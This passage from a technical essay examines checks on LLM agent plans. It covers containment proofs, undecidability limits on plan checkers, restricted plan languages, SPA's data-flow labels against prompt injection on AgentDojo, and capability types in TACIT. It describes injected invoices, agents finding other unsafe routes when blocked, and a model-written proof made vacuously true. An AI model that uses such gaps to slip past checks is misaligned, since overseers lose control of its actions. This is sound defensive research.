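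LangGraph has a similar safeguard for its own shared state. It raises an error if two parallel steps write to the same entry and the developer hasn't defined how to combine the values, according to LangChain's *INVALID_CONCURRENT_GRAPH_UPDATE*. The bank's balance isn't an entry in that state, so two conflicting payments wouldn't trigger the error.

### Whether the runtime follows the graph

Approving a graph achieves little if the software that runs it can do something else. LLMCompiler allows this by design, since it can send intermediate results back to the model, which then writes new tasks that nobody has reviewed. Kim and colleagues note that simple branches don't require replanning, because a planner can write out both alternatives in advance. In LangGraph, a paused run continues on whatever version of the graph the developer has since compiled, so later steps may differ from the ones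 a user approved. LangChain also warns that after a pause or a retry, a step runs again from its beginning. A step that pays a bill and then pauses for confirmation would pay it twice, unless the request carries an identifier that lets the bank recognize the repeat.

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) aim to prove that an agent framework enforces its rules whatever the model does. They study PocketFlow, a minimal framework that runs agents as graphs of steps, and write the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They represent the model as a procedure with no body. The proof can't rely on any assumption about what this procedure returns, so it has to cover every action the interface allows, including those a hostile model would choose. They then compare PocketFlow's main loop with a simpler abstract machine that obeys the safety policy. They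 show that the two start in matching states and that every step of the loop matches a permitted step of the machine, so the policy holds for runs of any length.

The policy's three rules allow the agent to read files only inside its workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. If `bank.pay` were on the list, these rules would allow a payment of 4,800 euros, and they don't require payments to follow an approved invoice graph. The method can handle rules about arguments and earlier steps, so a developer could add both requirements, but someone would have to write and prove them.

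Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Moon and Varshney found that a proof could succeed without protecting anything. In one experiment, the template of safety rules didn't fit the application. A model that could see the application's code left the relevant record empty, which made the rule about its entries trivially true. In the same way, "every payment is under 500 euros" is true of an empty list of payments. Dafny accepted the proof, and three extra tests for weak specifications didn't catch the problem.

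The guarantee also depends on every effect passing through the verified loop. If a step's code can contact the bank directly, the proof doesn't cover payments made that way. The proof doesn't model steps running at the same time either, so it wouldn't rule out the conflict between payments A and B.

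## What no checker can decide about a program

Moon and Varshney's proof covers one small framework and three fixed rules. It would be far more convenient to have a general checker that could take any plan in an ordinary programming language and always correctly answer a question such as "Can this plan pay a stranger?" Mathematical results from 1936 and 1953 show that no such checker can exist. People often read too much into these results, and their proofs are short enough to give here.

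### The halting problem

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops when run on that input. A solution would have to be a single procedure that always finishes and is always right.

Suppose a programmer had written such a procedure as a function called `halts(program, input)`, which returns true or false. The programmer could then write this:

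```
def contrary(text):
    if halts(text, text):
        while True:
            pass
```

The function `contrary` takes the text of a program and calls `halts` to check whether that program halts when given its own text as input. If so, `contrary` loops forever; otherwise, it stops at once. When `contrary` runs on its own text, it therefore runs forever if `halts` returns true and stops if `halts` returns false. Both answers are wrong, so nobody can write a correct `halts`.

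The argument goes back to Turing's *On Computable Numbers* (1936), which addressed a slightly different question. Turing's machines were meant to keep printing the digits of a number forever. He called a machine circular if it only ever prints finitely many digits and circle-free otherwise, and proved that no machine can determine from any machine's description which kind it is. Later authors restated the problem as whether a machine stops.

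### A payment that waits for another program

Let `P` be any program that only computes. It has no access to the bank or any other tool, and an error inside it counts as stopping. An agent could put these two lines at the top of the invoice plan:

```
P()
bank.pay(stranger, 400)
```

The script makes the payment if and only if `P` halts. Suppose a checker could always determine correctly whether any given plan pays the stranger. Anyone could then find out whether some `P` halts, without running it, by pasting it above the payment and giving the resulting script to the checker. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker can exist.

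*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the same construction but replaces the payment with a step that harms humans.

The same limit applies to more than payments to strangers. Rice (1953) proved the general theorem in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, and Franco and Gershenson (2026) give its usual modern form in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. The theorem covers any set of programs whose membership depends only on what a program computes. If two programs return the same results for the same inputs and run forever on the same inputs, such a set contains both or neither. An algorithm can decide which programs belong to the set only if the set is empty or contains every program.

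The theorem covers what programs compute, not how they are written. Software can easily decide whether a script contains the text `bank.pay` or has fewer than 100 lines. The theorem doesn't apply to these properties because two scripts that behave identically can differ in both. It also doesn't strictly cover payments, which are effects rather than values of a function. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) extends the result to visible actions. For any rule that permits some programs and forbids others based only on their visible actions, no checker can always decide whether a program obeys the rule. A program that has done nothing visible so far may still act later.

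If a plan breaks a prohibition, such as by paying the stranger, running it long enough will prove that it does. If it never breaks the prohibition, no amount of running will prove that, and no other kind of evidence can do so for every harmless plan. Requirements that have to hold for every input are even harder to check. Suppose the user must receive a summary whatever is in the mailbox. A summary this week doesn't prove that the plan will send one for next week's mail, and a run that hasn't sent one yet may just be slow. Pérez-Acle proves that no method based on finite evidence can confirm all the plans that obey a rule of this kind, or all the plans that break it.

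A hard case can be short and perfectly readable. This plan is adapted from one of his examples:

```
n = 4
while is_sum_of_two_primes(n):
    n = n + 2
bank.pay(stranger, 400)
```

An agent's script could go through the even numbers above 2 and pay a stranger if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture holds that no such number exists. Mathematicians have tried to prove it since the 18th century, and there is no counterexample below 4 × 10^18. A reviewer can understand every line of this script and still not know whether it would ever make the payment.

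### What follows for a particular plan

The theorems show that no single checker can be right about all programs. They don't rule out a correct verdict on the invoice plan, whose loop goes through a finite list once and contains one payment step, which depends on one comparison.

Alfonseca and colleagues drew a much stronger conclusion, that nobody can fully contain a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. Their argument depends on the extra assumption that such a machine must be able to run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. They reject formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets a specification) for containment because it works only on restricted classes of programs and inputs.

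The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied the next month with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It objected that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof. Engineers can also write code that is easy to verify, and they could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. CSER added that complex programs can still have unintended consequences that nobody predicts in practice.

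This reply seems right about the mathematics. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate checks remain possible, though with some positive rate of error. However, a checker's errors can all be false alarms. A checker that rejects every plan it can't prove harmless will reject the Goldbach plan, but that doesn't affect a user who just wants to pay bills.

CSER's suggestion about subroutines holds up less well now that developers routinely give agents a tool that runs whatever code the model writes. Franco and Gershenson model an agent as a loop in which a language model requests programs and reads their results. One of their agents requests a harmless program and then, if it returns a result, a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is safe means predicting whether the first program halts. The paper's title is stronger than its theorems, which don't rule out proving that a particular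 agent is safe. But the theorems do show why deciding whether an agent will ever run something harmful is much harder than deciding whether to accept a plan, which is one fixed text that the reviewer is free to refuse.

Every sound checker rejects some harmless plans. Pérez-Acle shows how to build such a plan from the checker's own code. The plan runs the checker on itself, performs the forbidden action if the checker passes it, and otherwise does nothing. A sound checker can't pass this plan, because the plan would then be harmful. The plan therefore never performs the forbidden action, and the checker has rejected a harmless program only slightly longer than the checker itself.

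Such plans seem to be rare unless someone sets out to write them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a very simple machine, each with between 4 and 24 instructions. About 1.6 percent were unsafe. Watching a program for 8 steps missed up to 30.2 percent of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, while watching for 128 steps missed none. But he excluded programs whose true behavior his methods couldn't establish, where missed violations would be most likely. Random instructions are also a poor model of what an agent writes.

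### Finite memory and time limits

The halting problem assumes unlimited memory, which real computers don't have. A program with *n* bits of memory can be in at most 2^*n* states. If it receives no new input and hasn't paid the stranger after 2^*n* steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat forever without paying. Whether it will ever pay is therefore decidable in principle. But one kilobyte of memory (8,192 bits) allows about 10^2466 states, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, so running the program for that many steps is impractical.

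Cleverer methods can't remove this problem in general. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about programs with *n* bits of memory needs at least roughly *n* bits of its own, and that for some programs it needs on the order of 2^*n* steps. Franco and Gershenson reach a similar conclusion for agents with bounded memory and tools that always finish. Deciding whether such an agent will ever request a dangerous program is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Nobody knows a fast method for any problem in that group. A verifier that can only observe the agent's choices may have to examine every situation the agent can be in. An agent that remembers ten results with ten possible values each can be in just over ten billion situations.

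These are worst cases. A checker that proves something about `bill.amount < 500` covers every possible amount at once, without visiting each state.

Stopping every plan after, say, one minute also makes the question decidable, because the checker can run the plan in isolation for a minute and see what it does. But no checker can always be right and always be much faster than that. The proof again uses a plan that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any verdict that arrives before the time limit is wrong. Pérez-Acle built such plans against eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The only checker that correctly judged the plan built against it was the one that ran the plan for the full limit. Running the plan for half the limit failed every time, and so did searching its text for the forbidden action.

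For everyday plans, an extra minute of computing matters little. The main problem is that a trial covers only one week's mail. A time limit also doesn't undo what the program has already done. If the minute runs out after two payments, the money has been sent and the user never gets the summary.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose that AI systems in general be forced to stop and be built from parts already proved correct. The word "resolve" overstates the result, because a decidable question can still take far too long to answer. Their preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), describes a more practical idea, in which software judges each output as the system produces it and replaces any that fails with a harmless default. The wrapper around `bank.pay` that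 refuses large payments works the same way, without anyone having to predict what the script will do.

### Choosing what to give up

Every practical checker gives up part of the impossible ideal. Some give up several parts at once.

| Way around the theorem | What it costs | On the invoice plan |
|---|---|---|
| Accept false alarms | The checker rejects some harmless plans | Reject the plan unless the checker can prove that every payment is under 500 euros |
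| Accept misses | The checker passes some harmful plans | Search the script for known bad patterns, such as a fixed account number |
| Bound the runs | Some useful runs stop halfway | Stop after one minute or 20 payments |
| Restrict the language | Agents can't express some plans | Allow loops only over lists that already exist, so every loop ends |
| Require a proof from the author | Agents must do more work, and some safe plans fail for lack of a proof | Have the agent supply a proof of the limit, which the checker only has to verify |

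The Linux operating system already takes this approach with eBPF programs, small extensions that users can load into its core. Before a program loads, a verifier checks it and rejects any program it can't prove safe. This means it rejects some safe programs too, which programmers rewrite until they pass.

Pérez-Acle points out that a checker only needs to pass the plans the user is entitled to have accepted and reject the forbidden ones. It doesn't have to recognize every harmless plan. If the user just wants bills paid, the checker could accept only scripts that match the eight lines of the invoice plan exactly, except for the number of days and the payment limit, which can be at most 500 euros. A simple text comparison can decide whether a script matches.

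### The cost of false alarms

When harmful plans are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can mean that most alarms are false. Suppose 1 plan in 1,000 is harmful, and a checker flags every harmful plan but also 5 percent of the good ones. Out of 100,000 plans, it flags all 100 harmful ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 good ones, so only about 2 percent of its 5,095 alarms are real.

If a person spends five minutes on each alarm, reviewing them all takes about 425 hours, or more than four hours for each harmful plan found. For half of the alarms to be real, the checker could flag only about 0.1 percent of the good plans. The share of alarms that are real also depends heavily on how common harmful plans are. If 1 plan in 100 were harmful, about 17 percent of the same checker's alarms would be real.

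If 98 of every 100 alarms are false, people will probably start dismissing them, much as Claude Code users came to approve nearly every prompt. They would then miss real problems, even though the checker flags every one.

Rejecting plans automatically avoids this problem but creates another, because the agent can try again. If a checker misses 1 percent of harmful plans and an agent submits 100 different harmful versions, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one gets through, if the misses are independent. A sound checker never accepts a plan that violates the property it checks, however often the agent tries, but the agent may find a harmful plan that the property doesn't cover.

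*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes an experiment in which software blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions. The agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of their tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, because they found other unsafe routes. This finding comes from a single study, and the review calls for replication.

### Language features that defeat analysis

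In practice, checkers usually fail because ordinary programming languages have convenient features that hide what a script does, and rarely because of plans like the Goldbach one. When a plan uses such a feature, the checker must either reject the plan or guess what it does.

The most damaging feature lets a program build code from text while it runs. In Python, the line `exec(message.body)` runs the body of an email as a program. The script needn't mention payments, because the email's sender can write that part of the plan. Franco and Gershenson describe the same problem with lists of approved tools. If the list includes an interpreter, an agent can run any program while requesting only approved tools, because it can pass the dangerous program to the interpreter as data.

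Reflection, which lets a program examine itself or choose its own parts by name, causes similar trouble. The line `getattr(bank, action)(account, amount)` calls whichever bank function the variable `action` names. If that name comes from a file or an email, a text search for `bank.pay` misses the call, and the checker has to treat the line as a possible call to any function in `bank`.

In a dynamically typed language such as Python, a variable can hold any kind of value, so the checker may be unable to determine what even a simple operation does. Python chooses which code to run for `bill.amount < 500` when it reaches that line, based on the kind of value in `bill.amount`. If the value is a number, the comparison works as expected. If the language model returned the text "480" instead, the script stops with an error. If the value is an object with its own definition of "less than", the comparison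 can return anything.

Aliasing occurs when two names refer to the same object, so that a change made through one name also shows up under the other:

```
draft = bill
if bill.amount < 500:
    draft.amount = 4800
    bank.pay(bill.account, bill.amount)
```

This script pays 4,800 euros. The first line gives the bill a second name instead of copying it, so changing `draft.amount` after the comparison also changes `bill.amount`. A checker that treats the two names as separate objects will pass the script. A sound checker has to work out which names might refer to the same object and, where it can't tell, assume that they do, which causes false alarms.

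Almost every line of a program can raise an exception, an error that interrupts the program, even if nothing in the text shows it. If `bank.pay` raises one on the third invoice, the invoice plan stops there, and the user isn't told about the first two payments. A checker that ignores exceptions would wrongly conclude that every completed run ends with a summary. A checker that includes them would have to reject the eight-line script, this time justifiably.

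A script can also start another program. A line such as `subprocess.run(["./close_month"])` gives the checker only the name of a file. That file may contain code in a different language, or it may change between the check and the run, so the checker also needs the other program's code or a description that it must assume is accurate.

The invoice plan doesn't need to use `exec` or reflection, or to start other programs by file name. A checker could refuse every script that does any of these and still accept this one.

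## Restricted languages for writing plans

A checker that rejects every script containing `exec` or reflection has to recognize all the forms those features can take. A simpler approach is to have the agent write its plan in a language without them. Engineers have used such languages for years in build tools, configuration files and operating systems, and researchers are now designing them for agents.

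### How a language can guarantee an end

A program usually runs forever because a loop's condition never becomes false or a function keeps calling itself (recursion). A language can prevent both by omitting `while` loops, forbidding recursion and allowing loops only over finite lists that already exist.

Every program in such a language ends, and the proof starts with the smallest parts. A single operation ends, assuming that every built-in function and tool call does. Two steps in a row end if each of them ends. A branch runs one of two parts, both of which end. A loop over *n* items runs its body *n* times, and the body ends each time. Programs are built only from these pieces, so they all end.

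The list must not grow during the loop, however. In Python, this code keeps going until the computer runs out of memory:

```
for message in invoices:
    invoices.append(message)
```

The invoice plan already meets these conditions, and a checker can use the same reasoning to work out a limit on its tool and model calls from the text. With *n* invoices, the plan makes one search, *n* extractions, at most *n* payments and one email, for a total of at most 2*n* + 2 calls. The checker can also answer any question about how the plan behaves on a particular input by running it to completion with mock tools.

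Even if every run of a plan ends, questions about all its possible inputs can be undecidable. Suppose a plan reads a number from an email, simulates another program for that many steps, and pays a stranger if that program has halted by then. Every run of this plan ends, but some number leads to a payment if and only if the other program eventually halts. A checker that could always tell whether such a plan might pay the stranger would therefore solve the halting problem.

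Banning endless loops is not enough to make such questions decidable. If the language also bans calculation, so that plans can only copy values from one step to another, software can trace each value through the plan's text and list everything that might reach `bank.pay`.

### Restricted languages in use

Starlark is a cut-down Python that Google created for its build tool, Bazel, to describe how to build software from source files. According to Bazel's manual, *Starlark Language*, it has no `while`, recursion, classes or exception handling, and changing a collection while looping over it is an error. VirtusLab's *Starlark Syntax Basics* adds that Starlark code has no reflection and can't reach the file system, the network or the clock. Because of these restrictions, the same file always gives the same result, and Bazel can load many files in parallel. Google moved hundreds of thousands of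 build files to Starlark in 2017, which was manageable because the syntax stayed close to Python's. The invoice plan would need little change beyond moving its loop into a function, since Bazel doesn't allow loops at the top level of a file.

Even so, Starlark doesn't fully guarantee termination. *Starlark in Go*, the guide to one of its interpreters, warns that a program can easily use up all available time and memory. A program can run forever without recursion if it puts a list inside itself and applies a built-in operator that works through every nested item. The proof above doesn't cover this case because it assumed that built-in operations end. The interpreter can stop a program after a set number of steps, but a single step may be very slow, and no setting limits memory. For untrusted code, the guide recommends a separate process with limits that the operating system enforces.

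Dhall, a typed language for configuration files, has a stronger guarantee. The blog Haskell for all (2016) introduced it with the promise that evaluation always halts. Software can reduce any Dhall file to a normal form, which is plain data with all the functions worked out, and the file's type limits how complicated that data can be. A reviewer can therefore read the result instead of the program. For example, a Dhall program for paying ten known bills could expand into a list of ten payments for the user to approve. The invoice plan can't expand like this before it runs, because the list of invoices is still in the mailbox.

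Google's Common Expression Language (CEL) is narrower still. A CEL program is a single expression that calculates a value and changes nothing. It can test or transform each item in a list but has no other loops. Google's *Common Expressions For Portable Policy and Beyond* (2024) gives the example `object.spec.replicas <= 5`. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, can use this rule to reject a configuration that specifies more than five copies of a program. CEL can't express the invoice plan because it can't make payments, but it could express a rule like `payment.amount < 500` for other software to apply. Cedar, a language for access rules, is restricted in a similar way.

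Because CEL expressions always end, Kubernetes can calculate the most computation a rule could need before accepting it. Google's *Kubernetes CRD Validation Using CEL* (2023) explains that a rule usually exceeds the limit only if it does something like compare every item in a list with every other item, and the list has no declared maximum length. Declaring one usually solves the problem. pkg.go.dev's *cel* (2024) gives the limits as a million cost units for one expression, or about a tenth of a second, and ten million overall.

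These estimates also produce false alarms. Speed (2024), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, gave a talk about fairly simple rules that Kubernetes rejects as more than 100 times over budget. Red Hat describes one bug in which the estimator ignored the maximum length that authors had declared for one type of value.

The eBPF verifier in Linux has become more permissive. It originally rejected every program with a loop. According to eBPF Docs, programmers had the compiler write out each repetition separately, which made programs longer and wasn't always possible. Since Linux 5.3, the verifier has accepted loops that it can prove will end. It checks every repetition, so a loop that repeats 100 times, with 20 instructions and a few branches, counts as several thousand instructions. Alden (2025) explains in *Taking BPF programs beyond one-million instructions* that the verifier refuses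 to process more than a million instructions for any program.

Most programs never reach that limit, but *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2023) reports that the developers of Cilium, a large networking project, regularly adjust their code to satisfy the verifier. Linux 5.17 added a function that runs a loop on the program's behalf, for up to about eight million iterations according to eBPFChirp's *Loops and Iterators in eBPF*. The verifier checks the loop's body only once, because the kernel controls the repetition and guarantees that it stops. Adding this function to the trusted base makes eBPF more useful.

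### Slow and harmful programs that always end

Five nested loops, each over 100 items, run their innermost line 10 billion times, which takes nearly three hours at a million repetitions per second. Ten nested loops would take about three million years at the same speed.

CEL has this problem too. Google describes it as running in linear time, meaning in proportion to the size of the input, but that isn't true when list tests are nested. If 30 tests are nested, each over a list of two items, the innermost test can run more than a billion times. For an agent, the number of tool calls will usually matter more than computing time. A plan that loops over 100 messages for each of 100 contacts could send 10,000 emails within minutes.

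A program can also end quickly and do great harm:

```
bank.pay(stranger, bank.balance())
```

This plan makes two calls and, if the bank tool allows it, empties the account. Similarly, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page, the verifier guarantees that an eBPF program passes valid arguments to the functions it can call, but the people who make those functions available have to consider their safety themselves.

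### SPA's plan language

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a plan language in which a checker can trace where the arguments of every tool call come from. In its main example, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep its details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a hidden instruction. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". The hidden instruction is a prompt injection that could change the agent's plan. The account number could misdirect the payment even if the plan is exactly what the user wanted.

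In SPA, a language model called the planner writes the whole plan before any tool runs. It sees the user's request, the tool descriptions and a description of each result saved from earlier requests, but never the contents of an email or any other tool result. The plan is a list of steps in JSON, and there are six kinds:

- `retrieve` loads a saved result from an earlier request.
- `tool` calls a tool, and is the only step that can affect the outside world.
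- `q-llm` gives text to a separate, "quarantined" language model, which has no tools and must return data in a declared form.
- `display` shows something to the user.
- `condition` makes one comparison and runs one of two branches.
- `loop` runs a group of steps once for each item in a collection.

The values in a step can be constants, variables, parts of variables, or lists and records built from these. Plans can't do arithmetic, insert values into text templates or define functions. A condition can't contain "and" or "or", so the planner has to nest one condition inside another.

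The invoice plan couldn't call `days_ago(7)` inside an argument, so the planner would have to write out the date or get it from a tool. It also couldn't build up the list `paid`, because variables created inside a loop disappear when the loop ends. To write the summary, the plan could instead fetch recent payments from the bank after the loop and have the quarantined model describe them.

Ordinary software checks that the plan is well formed, then checks where its data can flow. If the plan passes, a fixed interpreter runs the steps in order and can't add, remove or rearrange any. If any stage fails, SPA ends the request without telling the planner why or letting it try again. This prevents the planner from revising a harmful plan until the checker accepts it, but it also means that a harmless plan with a small formatting mistake can't be corrected and resubmitted. The interpreter also stops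 when a tool fails, so a refused payment can leave the job half done.

### Tracing the labels through the invoice plan

SPA attaches two information-flow labels to every value. One records how confidential the value is, and the other records its integrity, or how far the system can trust its source. Whoever deploys SPA can define many levels, but two of each are enough here: public and private, untrusted and trusted. A value that depends on several others takes the highest confidentiality and the lowest integrity among them. For levels in a simple order, the rule for combining two labels is:

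```
(c1, i1) + (c2, i2) = (max(c1, c2), min(i1, i2))
```

The deployer also sets the highest confidentiality that each tool may receive and the lowest integrity it accepts. The confidentiality limit prevents leaks, and the integrity limit stops outsiders from steering important actions. Every step inside a branch also takes on the labels of the comparison that controls the branch, and every step inside a loop takes on the labels of the collection the loop goes through, because anyone who can influence the comparison or the collection also influences what happens inside.

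Suppose `bank.pay` may receive private data but accepts only trusted inputs. The checker would label the invoice plan like this:

| Value | Confidentiality | Integrity | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search terms and the number 500 | public | trusted | They come from the user's request |
| `invoices` | private | untrusted | Anyone can send the user an email |
| `message` | private | untrusted | It comes from `invoices` |
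| `bill` | private | untrusted | The model's output inherits the labels of its input |
| Inputs to `bank.pay` | private | untrusted | The account and amount come from `bill` |

The checker rejects the plan at `bank.pay`, before the interpreter has even searched the mailbox.

Small repairs don't help. If the plan paid a fixed, trusted account instead of `bill.account`, the checker would still reject it, because untrusted emails determine how often the loop runs and whether the comparison succeeds. Looking up the supplier's account in the user's address book doesn't work either, because the name to look up comes from the invoice. The user could type each account number and amount into the request, but the agent would have little left to do. If the deployer let `bank.pay` accept untrusted inputs, the checker would accept the plan, but the plan could then pay whatever account a forged invoice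 named.

### What the labels prevent and what they cost

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in office work, messaging, travel and banking. They ran each task normally and also made 949 runs in which tool results contained hidden instructions from an attacker who knew which tools the task required. They also split the same tasks into conversations of two to five requests that build on one another, a version they called AgentDojo-MQ. A small model, GPT-5.4-nano, wrote the plans.

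| Benchmark | Label checks | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| AgentDojo | on | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | on | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Without the label checks, only four attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, so the checks could add little protection. All four were on the same banking task. Three caused unauthorized transfers and one changed a password. Most of the protection probably comes from writing the plan before reading any untrusted text, although Girrens and Wang didn't run the same model as an ordinary agent for comparison. The 0.2 percent attack success rate on AgentDojo-MQ is also doubtful, since the benchmark counted two travel runs as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected their plans.

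This probably understates the labels' value. The benchmark mainly tests attacks that try to give the agent new instructions, which a fixed plan already resists. A forged invoice containing the attacker's account number works without new instructions, so fixing the plan in advance does not stop it. Girrens and Wang also acknowledge that the benchmark hardly tests attacks that stay in saved results until a later request.

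With label checks on, the agent failed nearly half of the AgentDojo tasks it had completed without them. Success rates fell most on travel tasks, by 35 percentage points. The checks rejected about 53 percent of runs, and the share of runs that reached execution fell from about 81 to 37 percent. Like the invoice plan, the lost tasks often fail because they require the agent to act on outside information. The labels record where data came from but not whether it is true, so a real supplier's invoice gets the same label as a forgery.

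SPA's labels are also coarse. Each tool has one integrity requirement for all its arguments, so if `mail.send` accepts only trusted inputs, SPA will reject an email to the user that quotes an invoice, although only the recipient's address needs to be trusted. Girrens and Wang suggest separate requirements for each argument, separate labels for each field, and endorsement, in which a specific check raises a value's integrity. In the invoice plan, software could mark an account as trusted if it matches one the user has approved before. But the amount and the decision to pay would still be untrusted, so each would need its own check or a looser rule, and every such exception adds to the trusted base.

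Even the 29 percent may be too high. In a variant of SPA that hid the real tool descriptions from the planner, five banking tasks passed even though the plan never ran, because the benchmark's success tests were already satisfied at the start. A rejected plan also changes nothing, so some of the successes with label checks may have passed for the same reason.

### Working around a narrow language

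Models seem able to write plans in an unfamiliar language, though not yet very well. SPA's planner gets the language's full rules and three worked examples. Without label checks, about four in five runs reached execution, a respectable rate for a small model with no second attempt. But SPA completed only 53 percent of the tasks, so many of the plans that ran were incomplete or wrong. A larger model would presumably do better. A language close to Python, like Starlark, should also be easier for models.

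It is harder to stop work from moving where the checker can't inspect it. SPA plans can't add up a list of payments, so the planner's instructions suggest having the quarantined model calculate simple totals when no tool can. The labels still show whose data influenced the total, but a language model does the addition. PlanCompiler's model similarly moved a count into a database query.

Developers may find it easier to add a tool that runs Python, but then the restrictions on the plan language no longer limit what the agent can do. Scala's safe mode reduces the pressure to add such a tool by keeping a general-purpose language and restricting the effects its code can have, while Soteria, like SPA, has its own plan language.

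People will probably work around any language that blocks much of what they ask for. CEL lasted because a rule about a configuration file rarely needs more than a few comparisons, and eBPF lasted partly because its developers kept relaxing the verifier. A restricted language for agents seems most promising for routine jobs with few legitimate variations, such as paying a fixed list of suppliers from accounts the user has approved.

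## Effect types and capabilities

A checker can also let the agent use a full programming language and restrict only what its code can access. In an ordinary Python script, any line may open a file or contact a website, so a reviewer has to read every line to rule that out. Two ideas from programming-language research reduce this work. A capability is an unforgeable program value that a piece of code must hold to perform a given effect, such as opening a file. An effect type records which effects a piece of code may have. Together they let a compiler list what a plan of any length can access.

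### Two older ideas

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces capabilities to Dennis and Van Horn, who introduced them in 1966 as unforgeable tokens that control access to resources. Operating systems more often attach permissions to a user or a program, so every line of the program has all of them. A capability belongs to whatever code holds it, so one function can have it while another doesn't. Miller's 2006 doctoral thesis refined this idea into the object-capability model, in which code can use an object only if it holds a reference to it. Code gets a reference by creating the object or by receiving the reference from code that already has it. Python doesn't work this way, since any function can import a networking library and contact the bank.

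Effect systems have a separate origin. Lucassen (1987), in *Types and Effects*, proposed languages in which every expression has both a type, which describes the value it may return, and an effect, which describes what else it may do, such as make a payment. A compiler works out the effects of larger pieces of code by combining sets:

```
effect(a; b)            = effect(a) ∪ effect(b)
effect(if c: a else: b) = effect(c) ∪ effect(a) ∪ effect(b)
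effect(for x in c: a)   = effect(c) ∪ effect(a)
```

The second rule includes both branches because the compiler can't determine which one will run, so the result may list effects that never happen. A function's type records the effects of its body, and calling the function adds them to the caller's effects. *Koka* (Leijen, 2013) describes a language whose compiler infers these effects and whose function signatures show them.

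When a function takes another function as an argument, its effects can depend on that argument. For example, `map` applies a given function to every item in a list. *Polymorphic Effect Systems* (Lucassen and Gifford, 1988) handles such cases with variables that stand for effects. *What's in the Box* (Xu, Bračevac and colleagues, 2025) explains why this approach is awkward to add to an established language. Every function has to account for the effects of the functions it calls, so the extra notation spreads through existing code.

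Their solution for the language Scala, called capture checking, records capabilities instead. A type can carry a capture set, which lists the capabilities a value of that type may hold. Capabilities are ordinary variables and already have names, so the signature of `map` doesn't change. To convert Scala's collections library, Xu and colleagues had to change less than 5 percent of its roughly 30,000 lines.

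### The invoice plan in one line

With capture checking, the invoice plan could have this type:

```
payInvoices: () ->{inbox, model, bank, notifier} Unit
```

The empty parentheses mean the plan takes no further input, and `Unit` means it returns no useful value. The braces contain the capture set. Suppose `inbox` can search mail but not send it, `model` calls the language model, `bank` makes payments, and `notifier` sends email only to the user.

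A reviewer can tell from this line alone that the plan can't delete files, start other programs or email a stranger. This holds for every possible mailbox and for branches that rarely run, and it would still hold if the plan had 800 lines instead of eight. The reviewer has to trust the descriptions of the four capabilities, though, and how much the line rules out depends on how narrow those capabilities are. The original script uses one `mail` object for both searching and sending, so a plan with `mail` in its capture set could forward the whole inbox to anyone.

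The user's software can require this type in advance and have the compiler check each plan against it. A plan that also uses a `files` capability then fails the check, while a plan that uses fewer capabilities passes. If the user only wanted a list of bills due, the required set could be `{inbox, model, notifier}`. A reviewer could approve any such plan quickly because it cannot spend money.

### How TACIT checks an agent's code

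Odersky and colleagues at EPFL applied capture checking to agents in a system called TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types). The agent submits Scala code through MCP, and TACIT runs the code only if the compiler accepts it. The code reaches files, the network and other programs through a capability library. This library and the tools for handling secrets total about 1,000 lines.

TACIT assumes that a cloud company runs the agent's language model and that the user doesn't want it to see certain data. Whatever the code prints goes back to the model, so even a `println` can leak a secret. TACIT therefore wraps secret data in a type called `Classified`. Code can transform the data by passing a function to the wrapper's `map` method, which returns the result in a new wrapper. `map` accepts only pure functions, meaning those whose capture set is empty.

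Suppose `invoice` is a wrapped piece of text. The compiler accepts this line, which removes spaces from both ends of the text:

```
invoice.map(text => text.trim)
```

The function uses only its own argument, so its type is `String -> String`, which is what `map` requires. The compiler rejects this version:

```
invoice.map { text =>
  println(text)
  text
}
```

Here `println` needs an output capability, which TACIT calls an `IOCapability`. If `io` is that capability, the function has the type `String ->{io} String`. The compiler can't accept this as a pure function and reports that the capability "cannot flow into capture set {}". The check doesn't depend on what the invoice contains or why the agent wrote the line, so it also rejects a `println` that an honest agent added for debugging.

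The agent can still use text it can't see by sending the wrapped text to a second language model that the user trusts, such as one on the user's own computer. TACIT wraps that model's answer too. If the code prints a wrapped value, the cloud model receives only `Classified(****)`, while the user sees the real text through a separate channel. Values stay wrapped in later turns of the conversation, so the agent can ask for the length of a summary from an earlier turn without learning the number.

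Capabilities for files, the network and other programs expire. In this example, the code requests access to one folder:

```
requestFileSystem("invoices") {
  access("march.txt").read()
}
```

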